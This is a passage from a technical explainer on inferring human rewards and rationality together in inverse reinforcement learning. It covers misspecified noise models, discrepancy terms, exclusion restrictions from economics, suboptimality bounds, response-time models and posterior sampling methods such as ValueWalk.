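According to the table, the Boltzmann model tolerates any positive error in β. But Ghosal et al. and Carreno-Medrano et al. found that a β that is too high can ruin an inferred reward. The theorem differs from their experiments in two ways, and each difference explains part of the harm.

The theorem assumes unlimited data. Suppose the true β is 0.3, the observer assumes 5, and one option is better than the other by exactly 1. As the split of seven choices to five showed, a lead of two is then enough to make the observer more than 99.99% sure. But the demonstrator picks the better option only 57% of the time, so that lead is often in the wrong direction:

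| Choices observed | How often the observer is over 99.99% sure of the wrong option |
|---|---|
| 12 | 21% |
| 200 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | about once in a million |

The observer eventually settles on the right reward, as the theorem guarantees, but the theorem doesn't establish how much probability that reward should get before then. An observer who used the correct β would favour the wrong option just as often, but with appropriate doubt.

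The theorem also assumes that some permitted reward reproduces the observed choices exactly. When the vector of weights on speed and comfort had to have unit length, no such reward existed under the wrong β, so even unlimited data gave the wrong ratio between the two weights.

### Tempered likelihoods and stacking

Statisticians have several ways to stop an imperfect model from becoming too confident. One is to temper the likelihood by raising it to a power η between 0 and 1:

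p(R, φ | D) ∝ p(D | R, φ)^η p(R, φ)

With η at 0.1, 200 visits to the donut store count as 20, and the odds between the two wrong models fall from e¹⁰ to e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. But after 2,000 visits the odds return to e¹⁰. To keep them low permanently, the observer would have to reduce η in inverse proportion to the number of visits, which would in effect stop it from learning.

Tempering also doesn't change which explanation fits best. If the observer excludes contrary demonstrators, twelve choices of B still give odds of e⁶, or about 400 to 1, that B is better. If the family of demonstrators is right, an η of 0.1 makes the credible intervals about three times too wide. The right η depends on how wrong the family is, which the observer has to know from another source.

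A related method replaces the likelihood with a loss function chosen by the analyst and gives each parameter value a weight that falls exponentially with its loss. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) proposes this for computer simulations of physical systems. The loss determines which value the analysis settles on, and that value need not be the true one. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) points out that the parameters with the smallest squared error usually differ from the true physical ones.

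Stacking instead chooses the weights that make the combined prediction most accurate on held-out decisions. For the person with no preference between A and B, it gives equal weight to the models that predict 60% and 40%, because their average is exactly right. For the person who enters the donut store on one visit in ten, the models predict 30% and 35%, and no mixture of them is closer to 10% than 30% is. Stacking therefore gives all the weight to the model that predicts 30%, as the posterior does.

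Stacking weights also aren't probabilities that a reward is true. Equal weights on "prefers A" and "prefers B" predict the indifferent person well, though both are false. The careful and contrary explanations of twelve choices of B predict the same behaviour, so every division of weight between them scores equally well, and only a prior can determine the division. Stacking may even favour the wrong reward, as predictive accuracy did in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

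### Adding a term for what the model leaves out

Instead of adjusting the weights, an observer can add an unknown error to the model. Scientists who fit computer simulations to measurements call this error a discrepancy term. An observation z at setting x is then

z = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here f is the simulation, θ contains its physical parameters, and δ is the unknown difference between the simulation and reality. *Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) examines what including δ can and can't correct.

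Their example is a machine that turns effort into work. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the numbers. The simulation assumes that work equals efficiency times effort, and the true efficiency is 0.65. But friction reduces the output at higher effort, and the simulation ignores it. Without a discrepancy term, measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4 give these estimates:

| Measurements | Estimated efficiency | Stated standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
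|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |

With unlimited measurements, the estimate would settle at 0.565 and its stated uncertainty would shrink to zero. Measurements at efforts between 2 and 6 would instead give 0.529, because friction matters more in that range. An inferred reward can likewise depend on the situations in which an observer happened to watch the demonstrator.

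O'Hagan then adds a flexible discrepancy term δ, modelled as a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over smooth curves) with mean zero. The posterior for the efficiency becomes much wider and stops narrowing with more data, but it still misses the true value. Predictions become accurate within the measured range but not far outside it. For any efficiency, some curve δ makes the model match reality exactly, so the data can't determine how much of the output to attribute to the efficiency and how much to δ. Likewise, for any reward, some planner reproduces a person's behaviour.

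The same thing happens with the demonstrator who keeps choosing B. Suppose the log-odds of choosing B are 5 if B is better and −5 if A is better, plus an unknown error δ. If unlimited observations show that the log-odds are 5, then δ must be 0 if B is better and 10 if A is better. With a normal prior for δ centred on zero, the result depends entirely on its standard deviation:

| Standard deviation of δ | Probability that A is better |
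|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 38% |

With the discrepancy term, the family of demonstrator models includes the contrary demonstrator, which it previously excluded. The observer is no longer certain of a false conclusion, but must decide in advance how common large errors are. The allowance for an outdated map that everyone shares, with its standard deviation of 0.3, was a discrepancy term of this kind.

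Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only when they gave the discrepancy a realistic prior. O'Hagan's version of this prior assumes that friction is absent at zero effort, sets in gradually, and reduces the output more and more as effort increases. The measurements alone could not have supplied this knowledge of how the simulation fails.

More recent work on simulations has kept this requirement. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends a discrepancy term, with careful priors and validation, when the differences between data and predictions follow a smooth pattern. Friction would leave such a pattern, but a contrary demonstrator leaves none. *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration* (2026) trains a network on simulated data with many different artificial discrepancies, so that it learns which features of the data can still be used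 to infer the parameters. The choice of artificial discrepancies then acts as the prior.

For a human demonstrator, knowing a situation in which people rarely make mistakes would be equivalent to knowing that friction vanishes at zero effort. A near-sighted person chooses well one step from the goal, so an observer could require δ to be zero there and let it grow with distance. Choices near the goal would then determine the reward, and choices further away would show how the person's planning falls short.

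## Evidence and assumptions that separate rationality from reward

Demonstrations alone can't show which of a person's actions are mistakes, so an observer needs something more to separate rationality from reward. It may be an empirical fact, such as the finding that people decide faster when one option is much better than the other. It may be a design choice, such as the layout of a maze. Or it may be a normative assumption about what counts as a mistake, such as the view that Alice's stop at the donut store was a lapse. New data can correct a false belief about the facts, and an observer can redesign an experiment, but observing more behaviour can't correct a false normative assumption.

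### Tasks with a known reward

If the observer knows the reward in some tasks, the person's choices in those tasks are evidence of how they plan. Ghosal and colleagues used such choices to fit the rationality parameter β, and Shah and colleagues used them to train a neural planner. The observer then assumes that the person plans the same way when the reward is unknown.

The assumption that a person's rationality stays the same across settings can fail because people concentrate harder in a paid experiment than at home. β also depends on the units of reward. Someone who picks the option worth one more point 73% of the time has a β of 1 per point. To use this number for a choice between two jobs, the observer would have to know how many more points the better job is worth. A planning horizon of five steps isn't measured in units of reward, so it carries over more easily.

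The observer may also be wrong about the reward in the known task. A participant who clicks at random to finish early seems to have a β near 0, but may be pursuing free time very efficiently. The experimenter chooses how points are awarded, but treating every lost point as a mistake is a normative assumption.

### One planner in many environments

An observer can also watch the same person in different environments and assume that the reward and planner stay the same. This removes ambiguities that depend on a single environment. In the earlier example with a stop on the way, adding 900 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it changed nothing for a person with a discount factor of 0.9. If a second environment makes everyone wait one step at the stop before leaving, the same changes add 900 − 0.9² × 1,000 = 90 to the value of that route, so a person with the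 altered reward may choose differently.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite proofs that demonstrations in several environments can identify the reward up to a constant under certain conditions. Their own method lets the observer choose the environments. For each available environment T, it finds the policy π with the smallest expected loss, averaged over the observer's current beliefs about the reward, and then picks the environment where even this loss is largest:

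max over T of min over π of E[best possible return in T − return of π in T]

For example, an observer knows that goal A is worth 10 and thinks goal B is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. In a maze where A is nearer, going to A is best either way, so the expected loss is 0. In a second maze, A is out of reach and an exit is worth 4. A robot that goes to B loses 4 if B is worthless, or 2 on average. A robot that takes the exit loses 6 if B is valuable, or 3 on average. The smallest expected loss in this maze is 2, so the method selects it for a demonstration, where the person's choice shows what B is worth.

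In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' mazes, the demonstrator walks to the nearest of three goals and avoids lava. Repeating the demonstration there would reveal only one goal. After demonstrations in three mazes chosen by their method, the estimated reward showed all three goals and most of the lava.

The Bayesian version of the method models the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational, with a β that reflects the observer's judgement of their skill. An observer could instead average the loss over a joint posterior on the demonstrator's reward and way of planning. This would favour mazes where near-sighted and far-sighted people behave differently, provided the difference mattered for the robot's plans. The choice of mazes is a design decision, but the assumption that a person plans the same way in all of them is empirical, and may be false if an unfamiliar maze confuses people. An observer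 cannot use any maze to identify a contrary demonstrator, who avoids what they like everywhere, so ruling out such a demonstrator remains a normative assumption.

### Exclusion restrictions in economics

Economists face a similar problem when they infer patience from choices. In dynamic discrete choice models, a person who saves little may discount the future heavily or may enjoy spending. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) restates a 2002 result by Magnac and Thesmar that, for any discount factor, some reward explains the choices perfectly. The usual remedy is an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some circumstance changes a person's future prospects without changing the immediate reward.

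In the US prescription drug insurance data that Abbring and Daljord describe, for example, insured people paid 25% of additional costs until their yearly spending reached $2,510, and then 100% up to $5,726. Someone who looks ahead cuts back as they approach the higher price, while someone who ignores the future cuts back only after reaching it. If a prescription is worth the same to a person at either level of spending, we can infer from the early cutback how much they care about the future.

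Abbring and Daljord also work through a simulated case in which women choose each period whether to work. Work experience has three levels: novice, learning and seasoned. Working has a 75% chance of raising a woman's experience by one level, and not working has a 50% chance of lowering it. Novices and learners get the same immediate reward from working, −0.5, while seasoned workers get 0.5. Novices work 44% of the time, learners 56% and seasoned workers 71%.

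The log-odds of working are

immediate reward of working + γ × (expected future value after working − expected future value after not working)

The log-odds are 0.49 higher for learners than for novices. If the immediate reward is the same for both, the future has to explain the whole difference. Learners have more to gain, because they could soon be seasoned, and more to lose, because their experience can decline. For each discount factor γ, the observer can calculate the future values from the choice probabilities and see how much of the 0.49 they explain:

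| Discount factor | Difference explained by the future | Difference left for the immediate reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | −0.16 |

Every row fits the choices exactly, but only the true discount factor of 0.8 does so without a difference in immediate reward between learners and novices. If learners actually enjoyed work more than novices by 0.21, women with a discount factor of 0.6 would make the same choices, and an observer who relied on the exclusion restriction would still report 0.8.

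The observer must also fix the reward for not working, here at 0 for every level of experience, and assume a distribution for the random part of each choice. Abbring and Daljord write that Norets and Tang showed that every discount factor between 0 and 1 remains possible if the observer leaves this distribution almost unrestricted.

Even a true restriction may leave more than one possible discount factor. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, 0.34 and 0.95 both satisfy the restriction, because a person who cares little about a large change in prospects can behave like one who cares a lot about a small change. They prove that if the data meet a mild condition, only finitely many discount factors can satisfy the restriction, apart from values close to 1.

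Magnac and Thesmar proved that a different restriction leaves only one possible discount factor. In the work example, the restriction compares two plans. The first is to work now, not work next period and choose freely afterwards. The second is to stay out of work in both periods and then choose freely. The difference in value between these plans, apart from a part that the observer can calculate from the data, must be the same for novices and learners. Abbring and Daljord point out that this is hard to justify in practice, and that applied studies often mistakenly cite the theorem for the simpler restriction on immediate rewards. Using Magnac and Thesmar's formula that way in the work example would give an impossible discount factor of about 2.

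Abbring and Daljord show that data can sometimes refute an exclusion restriction by yielding an impossible answer, which alerts the observer to the problem. But a false restriction may also yield a plausible discount factor, as in the table, and the observer then gets no such warning.

### Patience and present bias

Present bias adds another unknown. A present-biased person multiplies all future rewards by an extra factor. If this factor is 0.7 and the daily discount factor is 0.9, a reward tomorrow counts for 0.63 of its value and a reward the day after for 0.567. If the two factors are swapped, tomorrow's reward still counts for 0.63, but the later one counts for only 0.441. To distinguish the two factors, the observer therefore needs choices that affect at least three periods.

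Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that if a person correctly foresees their own bias, two exclusion restrictions usually narrow the two discount factors to finitely many pairs. But in simulations, they could estimate only the product of the factors precisely, not either factor on its own. They also report that an earlier result by Fang and Wang, who studied mammography decisions and allowed people to be partly naive about their bias, doesn't hold, because its main claim has no implications for the model and its proof is incorrect and incomplete.

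Whether a circumstance leaves the immediate reward unchanged is a fact about the person, though choices alone may not reveal it. What to do with the resulting discount factor is a normative question. Economists generally treat a low discount factor as part of a person's preferences, while an assistant might treat it as short-sightedness and try to correct it.

### Assuming that people are nearly optimal

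A prior that people mostly get what they want makes the contrary planner and the indifferent planner improbable. The optimal starting point in Shah and colleagues' experiment acted as this kind of prior.

A prior that favours near-optimal choices fails when a mistake is the normal behaviour. If most people save too little for retirement, an observer with this prior will conclude that they care little about old age. Researchers can measure how close chess players come to the best moves because everyone agrees on the goal. For retirement saving, they would first have to know how much people value their later years, which is what they are trying to infer, so the prior is a normative assumption in that case.

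### Bounds on what each demonstrator loses

An observer can assume a limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses through mistakes, instead of specifying a prior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim and colleagues) develops this idea for groups in which nobody is optimal. The method needs only these limits, whereas hierarchical models, which also combine demonstrations from several people, assume a distribution of errors.

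Let d be a demonstrator's occupancy measure, the share of discounted time they spend on each pair of state and action. Their average reward is r · d, the sum of each pair's reward times its share. The rewards r can't be negative and must add up to 1. The demonstrator's loss is

SubOpt(r, d) = max over d′ of r · d′ − r · d

For each demonstrator k, the method keeps the set of rewards under which the loss is at most a declared limit εₖ. It then intersects these sets across all demonstrators. The conditions are linear, so a standard optimization program can search the intersection.

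Suppose there is one decision with options A, B and C, truly worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One demonstrator always picks B, with a declared limit of 0.2, and another always picks C, with a limit of 0.3. Consider these rewards:

| Reward for A, B, C | Loss from always picking B | Loss from always picking C | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (true) | 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
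| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The choice of C rules out the second reward, which the other demonstrator's choice could not. The third reward is still possible, even though it makes A, the best option, worthless. This is because the limits only require that B and C are not too bad, and nobody has chosen A.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. The set shrinks exactly when the new limit is smaller than the newcomer's largest loss under any reward still in the set. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition. If the earlier demonstrators visited n state-action pairs, and the newcomer spends a share α of their time on other pairs, any limit below α/n shrinks the set. This is because a reward of 1/n on every visited pair and 0 elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal but gives the newcomer a loss of α/n. With 10 visited pairs and 40% of the newcomer's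 time spent elsewhere, a limit below 0.04 is enough.

### When the true reward can be recovered

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about the gap, which is the largest loss that truly optimal behaviour d* would have under any reward in the set. In the three-option example, the third reward alone makes the gap at least 0.5.

The first guarantee is useful when a demonstrator, or a weighted average of several, comes close to the optimum. If d is that demonstrator's occupancy measure and ε the limit, or d and ε are the corresponding averages,

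gap ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

where ‖d − d*‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures. Someone who makes the best of two choices 99% of the time, with a limit of 0.01, guarantees a gap of at most 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03.

The second guarantee doesn't need anyone close to the optimum. It says that the gap is at most g if every wrong reward r̃, meaning one under which d* loses more than g, conflicts with some demonstrator's limit in a particular way. There must be a reference reward r′ under which d* is optimal and that demonstrator's loss is within g of the limit εₖ, without exceeding it. Moving from r′ to r̃ must also favour d* over the demonstrator. The demonstrator's loss under r̃ is then

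SubOpt(r̃, d*) + (r̃ − r′) · (d* − dₖ) + SubOpt(r′, dₖ) > g + 0 + (εₖ − g) = εₖ

The method discards the wrong reward r̃ because the loss exceeds the limit. Finitely many demonstrators can be enough to rule out every wrong reward. But the condition for this depends on the unknown optimal behaviour, so an observer can't check it from the demonstrations. It also requires limits with little slack.

Even when the gap is zero, the set still contains rewards that a robot can't plan with, such as the constant reward, which always stays in the set. To select a useful reward, Kim and colleagues pick the one that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy known to be much worse. This rule can fail when coverage is poor. In the example with three options, it gives A a reward of 0 if the baseline chooses at random.

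### Experiments with partial knowledge

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that teleport the demonstrator. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal plans as if it weren't there. In one series, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew a single, different portal. The comparison method was a maximum-entropy estimator, which fits one reward to all the demonstrations. The figures are averages over 20 random maps and show how much optimal behaviour loses under the inferred reward:

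| Demonstrators | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing skill | Intersection | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing skill | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Intersection | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second series supports the idea that complementary skills can replace a good demonstrator. But a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, so the results show that the inferred reward hardly conflicts with optimal behaviour, not that a robot using it would find that behaviour. The comparison method used a β of 1 for everyone, so the experiment doesn't show how well inferring β jointly with the reward would have done.

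In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each answer was a series of one to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They tested whether the model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. The model did so 70.2% of the time with the intersection method and 32.3% with maximum entropy, averaged over one to five demonstrators. With the intersection method, the rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five.

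This measure does penalize a constant reward. But the intersection method had an extra advantage. Its baseline answers replaced every tool with "unknown", the same error that the demonstrators made, so the researchers had in effect supplied it with examples of the mistakes.

### Why fixed values of β can fail

Kim and colleagues prove that a maximum-entropy estimator's error can stay large even when the first guarantee makes the gap arbitrarily small. In their proof, the estimator receives the declared limits and converts each into a fixed, positive β before inferring the reward.

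The counterexample has two options. One good demonstrator picks the better option 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01. Many bad demonstrators always pick the worse option and have a limit of 1, which excludes nothing. Under the intersection method, the bad demonstrators therefore have no influence, and the good one keeps the worse option from appearing better by more than about 0.01.

The maximum-entropy estimator treats every choice made with a positive β as evidence in favour of the chosen option. If it uses a β of 10 for the good demonstrator and 1 for each bad one, then by the formula in the proof, 27 bad demonstrators are enough to make it rate the worse option at least 0.5 higher. For any positive β values, enough bad demonstrators will have this effect. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for a method that learns from rankings of demonstrations.

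The proof doesn't cover estimators that infer β, but in this example inferring it from the choices alone would not help. If β can be any number from 0 upwards, the best explanation of the choices is that the 27 demonstrators are highly rational and the single dissenter chooses at random. Only the declared limits show that the majority is unreliable.

The limits must therefore come from outside the demonstrations, and they must be true. If the observer in the three-option example set a limit of 0.1 for the demonstrator who picks C, the method would discard the true reward. The observer would see no sign of the error, because the constant reward keeps the set from ever being empty. Extra constraints, such as one demonstrator outperforming another by a certain amount, can exclude the constant reward, but they must also be true. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting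 with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance.

A limit on the demonstrator's loss can be an empirical fact if the observer knows what to measure. A delivery company may know that a driver's routes use at most 5% more fuel than necessary. This limits the driver's loss only if fuel is what matters. If the driver also cares about quiet roads, the observer has to decide how much of any detour was a mistake before stating the limit.

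### What response times add

The time a person takes to choose gives evidence, beyond the choice itself, about how strong their preference is. Psychologists have long found that people answer faster when the options differ more, for example when judging which of two numbers is larger. The same pattern appears in choices between colours and between gambles.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this regularity to avoid assuming a particular shape for the noise. Suppose a person likes x better by 1 on 60% of occasions and likes y better by 2 on the other 40%. They choose x more often, although on average they like y better by 0.2. Response times reveal this mismatch, because the person is faster when choosing y.

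Let p be the share of choices of x, and let F(x)(t) and F(y)(t) be the shares of choices of x and of y that the person makes within time t. The person likes x at least as much as y on average if

(1 − p) F(y)(t) ≤ p F(x)(t) for every t

The condition means that, within any time limit, x must be chosen at least as often as y. Fast choices correspond to large differences, so when the condition holds, large differences in favour of y can't outweigh those in favour of x. In the example, the fastest choices are all for y, so the condition fails and the observer draws no conclusion.

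A more specific model, the drift-diffusion model, can also separate noise from the strength of preference. It assumes that a person accumulates noisy evidence, which drifts towards the better option at a speed v equal to the difference in reward. The person chooses one option if the total reaches a boundary at b, and the other if it reaches −b. A more cautious person has a higher b. The probability of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), so 2b corresponds to β and we can infer only the product bv from choices.

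Suppose two people both pick the better option 88% of the time, so bv = 1 for each. The average evidence at the moment of choice is b × (0.88 − 0.12), which must equal v times the average response time. If the first person takes 0.76 seconds on average, b and v are both 1. If the second takes 3.05 seconds, b is 2 and v is 0.5, which means the second person has a weaker preference but decides more carefully.

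This relies on another convention, which sets the model's noise per second to 1 for everyone. Doubling a person's noise, drift and boundary together would leave their choices and response times unchanged. A distracted person with strong preferences can therefore look like an attentive person with weak ones.

### Response times from many people

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to anonymous raters who may each make only one choice. Suppose every rater has a boundary of 2, 60% prefer answer A by 0.5, and 40% prefer answer B by 2. A gets about 53% of the choices, although raters prefer B by 0.5 on average. Echenique and colleagues weight each choice according to its response time and prove that, with enough data, the weighted average approaches the true average preference. They estimate the boundary from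 the fastest responses.

They tested this on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum today and $10 later. With 5,000 choices, the direction of the estimated preferences had a similarity of 0.998 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The improvement is small. The target was an average of estimates from each person's choices, so they could not check the result against true preferences. The method also assumes that all raters are equally cautious. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) goes further and fixes everyone's boundary at 0.5 in advance.

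*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids comparing response times between people. It ranks the choices within a group, such as all those by one rater, from fastest to slowest, and trains a reward model to predict larger reward differences for faster choices. In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, it needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match a model trained on choices alone. The method can't determine which of two raters cares more, because it uses only the order within each group. These tests used simulated response times, and the experiments on language models used agreement between raters instead.

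Response times help most when preferences are strong, according to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), which found improvements on three real datasets. When a rater always picks the better answer, their choices reveal little about how much better it is, but their response time still varies with the size of the difference. The same paper warns that response times may be unreliable when online workers' attention wanders.

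The link between decision speed and preference strength is empirical, so researchers can test it for a given task. It helps distinguish preference from noise, but not from temptation. If Alice grabs a donut without hesitating, a response-time model will infer that she strongly prefers donuts, but whether an impulse should count as a strong preference is a normative question.

### Statements and commitments

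An observer could ask Alice. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that she likes donuts best and that she prefers the café but gave in to temptation. Alice says she regrets the donuts. If people say this 60% of the time after giving in and 10% of the time after getting what they wanted, the probability that she gave in rises from 50% to 86%. If people express regret about donuts equally often in both cases, because others expect it of them, the probability stays at 50%.

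Those percentages are part of a model of how people talk about their choices, which is another part of the planner. Statements are behaviour, so the impossibility theorem applies to them too. People may also not know how strong their preferences are, which Kaufmann and colleagues mention as a drawback of asking raters directly.

Commitments are harder to dismiss than statements. Abbring and colleagues suggest using people's willingness to restrict their own future choices, for example by locking away savings, as evidence of present bias. A person with consistent preferences would gain nothing from the lock, so someone who uses one probably expects to want something different later. Not using one doesn't show that a person's preferences are consistent, because a naive person, who is unaware of their own bias, sees no need for a lock.

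A commitment also doesn't settle which of a person's conflicting preferences should count as the real one. Someone may lock away their savings in January and try to withdraw them in June. An observer who treats the January choice as the person's real preference and the June choice as a lapse has made a normative assumption, even if most people would make the same one.

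## Computing, checking and using the joint posterior

The formula for the joint posterior is short, but evaluating it takes a lot of computation. To calculate the probability of the demonstrations under a reward R and demonstrator parameters φ, the observer has to predict what such a demonstrator would do by solving a planning problem. In general, each new pair of R and φ requires a separate solution.

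Suppose the reward has three weights and the observer tries 20 values of each, together with 10 values of β and 10 discount factors. This grid has 20³ × 10 × 10 = 800,000 pairs. If the demonstrator model uses optimal action values, which don't depend on β, one solution serves all ten values of β, leaving 80,000 planning problems. A grid is practical for a problem as small as Alice's route to lunch. But if each of the nine tiles in the three-by-three grid had its own reward, 20 values per tile would give about 500 billion reward functions.

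### Sampling rewards and demonstrators together

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) replaces the full list with a random walk through the pairs. At each step, the algorithm proposes a new pair, often close to the current one, and compares the posterior probabilities of the two. In the simplest version, it always moves if the new pair is more probable. If the new pair is only a fifth as probable, for example, it moves with probability one fifth. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The observer can then marginalize over φ simply by keeping the sampled rewards and ignoring the φ values sampled with them.

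*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) samples rewards together with the demonstrator's options, multi-step routines that the demonstrator may choose as a unit. Every proposal requires planning, which starts from the previous solution to save time when the two solutions are similar. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) instead draws each proposal, including the demonstrator's noise level, from the prior. This is simple, but the sampler rejects nearly every proposal once the data have ruled out most of the prior.

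Other demonstrator parameters can replace noise in the joint posterior. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) infers how much agents care about one another's rewards and what each wants for itself. One of its two methods computes the behaviour that each candidate combination of these would produce. The other first infers which policies the agents may be following, then averages over those policies to get the rewards.

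### ValueWalk

Bajgar and colleagues designed their 2024 method, ValueWalk, to avoid repeated planning. Finding the action values for a given reward takes many rounds of calculation, but finding the reward for given action values takes only one. ValueWalk therefore samples action values:

1. Propose a complete set of action values Q.
2. Compute the reward they imply, R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, b)].
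3. Find the prior probability of this reward, with a correction for sampling Q instead of R.
4. Put Q into the Boltzmann rule to get the likelihood of the demonstrations.
5. Multiply the prior by the likelihood, and accept or reject Q and R together.

In the three-by-three grid, stepping down from the start has a value of 7.29, and the best action after that has a value of 8.1. The implied reward for stepping down is 7.29 − 0.9 × 8.1 = 0. The implied reward for stepping right is −21 − 0.9 × 10 = −30, the penalty on the unsafe tile.

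Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk, the original sampler by Ramachandran and Amir. They also built a version of PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to propose distant but plausible candidates. ValueWalk uses this technique too. Successive samples resemble each other, so the comparison counts effective samples, the number of independent draws that a chain is worth:

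| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo made it about 13 times as fast, and sampling action values made it another 24 times as fast.

ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. On three simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, it took 2 to 19 hours, while the approximate method AVRIL took one to five minutes. But fast approximations can get the uncertainty wrong. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried AVRIL's approach for choosing which demonstrations to request, found its uncertainty estimates unreliable, and used the two samplers instead. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues showed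 how much AVRIL depends on one tuning setting. On a nine-tile grid, raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 shrank the posterior standard deviation below 0.001 for eight of the tiles, and lowering it to 0.1 left the posterior close to the prior.

The ValueWalk experiments used a fixed β, although the 2024 paper notes that the Bayesian framework also allows a demonstrator model that is only partly known. Adding β would take little extra computation because it appears only in step 4, so the observer can propose a β along with Q and multiply by its prior. The paper describes a similar extension for unknown transition probabilities.

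Parameters that change how the demonstrator plans need more care. If the demonstrator has false beliefs about what actions do, step 2 still works if the observer replaces the true probabilities with the believed ones. Step 2 fails if the demonstrator has a short planning horizon, because the values computed by looking five steps ahead depend on those computed by looking four steps ahead, which the observer hasn't sampled. The observer then has to propose rewards and plan forwards.

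The correction in step 3 can also matter when the discount factor γ is inferred. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made little difference in practice, but they kept γ fixed. If the best action in each of nine states is to stay put, the correction equals (1 − γ)⁹. An observer who inferred γ without the correction would favour 0.9 over 0.5 by about two million to one before seeing any data.

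### Ridges and separate modes

If the observer doesn't fix the scale of the reward, doubling β and halving the reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. The posterior then has a long, narrow ridge of pairs of β and reward that fit equally well, and a sampler has to explore all of it.

*Problematic Posteriors*, part of the guide to Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian inference, measures how much harder such a ridge makes computation in a model where two numbers affect the data only through their sum. β and the reward trade off in the same way, because they enter the model as a product and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

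| Model | Steps per sample | Effective samples of the sum per second |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers, no prior | 1,400 | 200 |
| Two numbers, normal priors with standard deviation 10 | 150 | 1,900 |
| One number for the sum | 3 | 31,000 |

All three versions estimated the sum correctly, but without priors the two numbers being added ranged over thousands. Likewise, an observer could predict behaviour well from the product of β and the reward even if the reported β meant nothing. Software doesn't always warn of this problem. In *Illustration of simple problematic posteriors* (Vehtari, 2021), two parameters with the same role had a correlation of −0.999, and the automatic checks found no fault, although sampling took much longer than it should have.

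The best remedy is to sample the product u = βw directly. If the weights w must have unit length, β is the length of u, as in the example of speed and comfort.

The prior has to change along with the parameters. A flat prior on u favors large β, because there are far more long vectors than short ones. With k weights, it implies a prior on β proportional to β^(k−1). For five weights, a β of 10 gets 10,000 times the prior density of a β of 1. To give β the prior p(β) and treat all directions of w alike, the observer needs a density on u proportional to p(β)/β^(k−1).

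If the scale can't be fixed, proper priors (ones whose total probability is 1) on both β and the reward keep the ridge finite. Stan's guide warns that very vague proper priors solve the problem only in theory, because the sampler still has to explore an enormous ridge.

A posterior can also have separate modes, peaks with almost no probability between them, like the skilled and unskilled explanations for one driver's route. A chain that starts near one peak may never reach the other. In an example from Vehtari, each of four chains is equally likely to end at either peak. The chance that all four end at the same peak is 2 × (½)⁴ = 12.5%. Vehtari gives the risk of missing a peak as 6%, which is the chance of missing a particular one. Running more chains makes the observer more likely to find both peaks, but the share of chains at each peak need not match its probability.

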